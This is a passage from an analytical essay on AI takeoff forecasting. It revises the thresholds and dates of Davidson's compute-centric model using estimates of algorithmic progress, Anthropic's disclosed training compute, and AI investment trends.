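The next step is to multiply by the improvement in algorithms since 2020, for which estimates differ widely. Davidson assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, or rose about 1.3-fold a year, which he called conservative. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a 2024 estimate of 2.83-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put scores from 38 benchmarks on a single scale to compare models, and their estimate of about sixfold matches the top of that range.

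effective compute in 2025 = training computation × (yearly gain in efficiency)^5

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years | Effective FLOP of a run of 10^26 | Effective FLOP of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson) | 4-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 2.83-fold | 180-fold | 2 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^28 |
| 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 8 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^30 |

Every figure in the table is below 10^32. Even Grok 4 at the highest rate, sixfold, falls short by a factor of about 26. A run of 10^26 falls short by a factor of 130 at that rate and 5,500 at the 2.83-fold rate.

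The model's code also sets thresholds for smaller shares. With Davidson's best guesses, automation starts at 10^30 effective FLOP and reaches 5 percent at about 4 × 10^30. By those thresholds, the AI of 2025 could have automated between zero and 5 percent of cognitive tasks, and the 5 percent figure assumes both the largest run and the fastest rate. This range is weak evidence for the single-digit view, because Davidson chose the thresholds in 2023 as informed guesses and nobody has checked them against AI's performance at work.

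Part of the shortfall could come from leaving out the computation that AI uses while it works. Davidson thought that letting AI think for longer might reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. A reduction of two orders of magnitude would roughly close the shortfall at the sixfold rate. But this would count some progress twice, since the benchmark scores behind that rate already include models that think for longer. Thinking for longer would also require far more chips for each task, and the threshold requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the work.

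### What Anthropic disclosed about its training

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published unusually direct evidence on both factors in that calculation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

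The online discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest may have used more. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series but now thinks several of those models, including Opus 4.5 from November 2025, used less than 10^26.

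Correcting an overestimate of training compute changes effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, less than one might expect. Suppose outsiders believed that a model took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train and it really took 10^26. The model is just as capable as before the correction, so its algorithms must have been about four times more efficient than people thought, and its effective compute stays the same. Lowering the training figure without raising the algorithmic one makes the models of 2025 look weaker than they were.

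The same disclosure gives a reason to prefer the higher rate of algorithmic progress. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149, also with almost no change in loss. These gains came from reinforcement learning, so efficiency estimates based only on pretraining omit them, but Davidson's definition of effective compute includes every kind of algorithmic improvement.

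The forecasting model ranks all AI on one scale of effective compute, which is a weakness because it's unclear how some systems should be ordered. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so either could be ranked higher.

Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a new design that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, and that the growth rate depends heavily on which older algorithm is chosen for comparison. The conversion to "equivalent to 2020" therefore isn't fixed, and better data may not do much to shrink the factor of 40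 between the rates in the table.

### Moving the thresholds to fit an early crossing

If AI crossed 20 percent at the end of 2025, the threshold for 20 percent must have been no higher than the effective compute of the best models at the time. This lowers the estimated threshold from 10^32 to somewhere between 2 × 10^28 and 8 × 10^29. The threshold for full automation has to be chosen separately.

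The threshold for full automation can either fall with the 20 percent threshold, which keeps the gap at four orders of magnitude, or stay at 10^36, which widens it. The table shows both cases, assuming that the computation in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the recent rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| | Algorithms improve 2.83-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
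|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 20 percent | 2 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^29 |
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 14-fold | 30-fold |
| **Gap stays at four orders of magnitude** | | |
| Threshold for full automation | 2 × 10^32 | 8 × 10^33 |
| Full automation | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2028 |
| **Full automation stays at 10^36** | | |
| Gap, in orders of magnitude | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Full automation | Autumn 2032 | Early 2030 |

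To take one cell as an example, 30-fold growth is 1.48 orders of magnitude a year, and 4 ÷ 1.48 is 2.7 years.

If the gap is unchanged, the dates are close to the date that simple addition gives, but only because two errors cancel. The median simulation has a gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude and takes 2.9 years to cross it with substantial help from AI. In the table, the gap is wider and AI doesn't help, but effective compute grows much faster than the half an order of magnitude a year in Davidson's simplest calculation.

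It is hard to say which option is better, but the evidence from 2025 leans toward widening the gap. Lowering both thresholds makes sense if AI in general turned out to be easier to develop than Davidson thought. Widening the gap makes sense if text and code were easier for AI than he expected but other work was as hard as he expected. In 2025, AI could produce acceptable answers to most written office tasks, but it finished only one freelance project in forty. A gap of six or seven orders of magnitude is still within the range of one to eight that he found plausible.

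The dates depend more on growth in training than on either option. If the largest runs stopped growing and only algorithms improved, the autumn 2028 date would slip to early 2031 and the mid-2029 date to late 2034. That isn't far-fetched, judging by Kaplan's disclosure that a company at the frontier was still training most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026. But Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up even without much larger runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

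All of these dates assume no deliberate slowdown, since Davidson left out any unusually large effort to delay AI over its dangers. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026. According to Faisal, Amodei also proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using their most advanced new models for AI research. A six-week delay hardly changes the dates in the table, but a rule against using new models for AI research would weaken the feedback that makes Davidson's takeoffs short.

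### Why a late crossing need not mean late full automation

Suppose that AI will be able to do everything once effective compute reaches 10^36, and that effective compute grows 30-fold a year from 8 × 10^29 at the end of 2025. Full automation then comes in early 2030, regardless of when AI crosses 20 percent.

If the effective compute needed for full automation is fixed, crossing 20 percent later leaves a smaller gap and makes takeoff faster. If AI crossed 20 percent at the end of 2025, takeoff lasts a little over four years. If it crosses at the end of 2028, effective compute will have reached 2 × 10^34, and the remaining gap will be a factor of about 50. At 30-fold annual growth, closing that gap takes 14 months, so full automation still comes in early 2030, rather than in late 2031 as simple addition would suggest.

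The date AI reaches 20 percent has some effect on when full automation arrives, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work also speeds up research and economic growth. If AI reaches 20 percent early, it has longer to contribute, so full automation comes somewhat sooner. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a trade-off in which, for a given training requirement, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for full automation. Reaching 20 percent late would therefore delay full automation beyond early 2030, but by less than three years.

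The trade-off holds only if the cause of a slow takeoff doesn't also slow AI research. If takeoff is slow because firms struggle to fit AI around tasks it can't do, AI companies might have the same trouble in their laboratories, and AI would then help less with its own development than the model assumes. If the gap is wide and research depends heavily on its slowest tasks, the model itself can give a later date for full automation than it does with Davidson's best guesses.

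Davidson gives two reasons why the gap between 20 percent and full automation could be narrow. One is that automating only part of a job is difficult. The other is an extrapolation from the link between brain size and IQ in humans, which suggests that a brain ten times larger might span the whole gap. That would correspond to one or two orders of magnitude of training. He calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are.

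Someone who concludes that AI had automated 5 percent of cognitive tasks by 2025 needs to know why before changing their estimate of when full automation will arrive. If every kind of task is harder for AI than it seemed, full automation is further away too. If only the easier tasks are harder than they seemed, the main change is that society has less time between the first large effects of AI and the last. Low automation in 2025 is evidence for both explanations and does little to show which is correct.

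### The simulations that Davidson discarded

Davidson had to make a similar judgement about how much AI could automate when he was writing. He excluded settings that implied AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research, which reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The gap shrank because a low requirement for full automation is compatible with a wide gap only if AI is already doing a lot. If full automation takes 10^31 effective FLOP and the gap is seven orders of magnitude, 20 percent takes only 10^24. Davidson estimated that developers had already carried out a run of 3 × 10^24, so AI would have been past 20 percent when he wrote. In such cases he drew new values for the gap and the other settings but kept the requirement, because he took it from an earlier forecast that had already allowed for how far off full automation seemed.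 The narrower gap alone shortened the median takeoff from five years to about four.

The settings Davidson discarded had wide gaps and early crossings. Those settings would now fit an early crossing if full automation is still far away. If AI had already passed 1 percent in 2023, he discarded some of the most relevant simulations. He based the cutoff on the size of the AI market, which is a weak guide when AI costs a small fraction of a person's wage.

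Even so, the cutoff is fairly easy to reconcile with an early crossing. In the model's code, the 1 percent threshold is below the 20 percent threshold by a little less than half the gap. With a gap of 6.1 orders of magnitude and 30-fold growth a year, AI would have passed 1 percent in early 2024, after Davidson wrote. With a gap of 7.7 orders of magnitude and 14-fold growth a year, it would have passed 1 percent in late 2022, a few months too early for his cutoff, which is a small conflict given how rough the numbers are.

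The absence of full automation by December 2026 also rules out some gaps between 20 percent and full automation, but narrow ones rather than wide ones. If AI reached 20 percent at the end of 2025, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 11 to 23 over the next 11 months at the two rates above, so the gap must be wider than that.

### Investment rose before the model expected it

In the model, investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks. Annual growth in the labour and equipment used in hardware research then rises from about 4 percent to 17 percent. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run starts to triple every year, and spending on those chips doubles about every three years.

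In practice, investment in AI grew sharply before much cognitive work was automated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. The share of cognitive work actually automated was most likely still below 6 percent at the end of 2025.

The trigger depends on what AI could readily do, so low use doesn't prove that investors moved early. If AI crossed 20 percent at the end of 2025, it passed 6 percent between autumn 2023 and early 2025 under the adjusted thresholds, with wider gaps giving earlier dates. An investment surge in 2024 fits that range fairly well. If AI was still in single digits in 2025, investors were probably betting on what it would do later. Both readings are plausible, so the surge is poor evidence about the crossing date.

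Whether AI had reached 20 percent by 2025 matters more for the speed of takeoff than for the date of full automation. An increase in spending that Davidson expected to come with automation had already begun, which brings that date forward whether or not AI had reached 20 percent. But less of that increase may be left for the takeoff itself, and investors who have already spent heavily can't multiply their spending 17-fold many more times.

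However, little of the new computing power had gone into single training runs. If each H100-equivalent chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is typical in training, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, or 50 times the roughly 10^26 FLOP of a leading run. OpenAI couldn't have used all its chips this way, because it needed most of them for experiments and for serving customers. Still, moving chips to one big run is one of Davidson's two reasons for expecting a fast takeoff when AI is easy to develop, and in 2025 there was plenty of room to do it.

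### Forecasts that don't use the 20 percent mark

Epoch AI's GATE model uses the effective FLOP gap from Davidson, so it isn't an independent check on these dates. A forecast that does not use automation percentages is more useful.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in benchmark scores. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that rate continues for three more years, they expect the best AI in October 2028 to have a 50 percent time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

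If AI crossed 20 percent early, simple addition puts full automation at almost October 2028. AI with a 17-week time horizon would be extremely useful, but it would still fail at half of tasks that long. GPT-5.2's time horizon was about seven times shorter at 80 percent success than at 50 percent. If that ratio held, AI in late 2028 would reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about two and a half weeks. The tasks used to measure these time horizons also come mostly from software, where AI is further along than in other fields. On this trend, the end of 2028 looks too early for full automation.

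METR found that Anthropic's scores on a similar index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. If the whole field sped up by the same factor from then on, AI would reach the level forecast for October 2028 around the middle of 2027. Full automation by late 2028 would then be more plausible, though the forecast would still not directly cover work that benchmarks leave out.

Patel makes a bolder forecast, that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. That is close to full automation, which also requires enough chips and for firms to profit from using AI. The date is equally consistent with AI crossing 20 percent early, followed by four years of takeoff, and with AI crossing it at the end of 2028, followed by little more than a year. Someone who agrees with Patel about 2030 can therefore hold either view about 2025.
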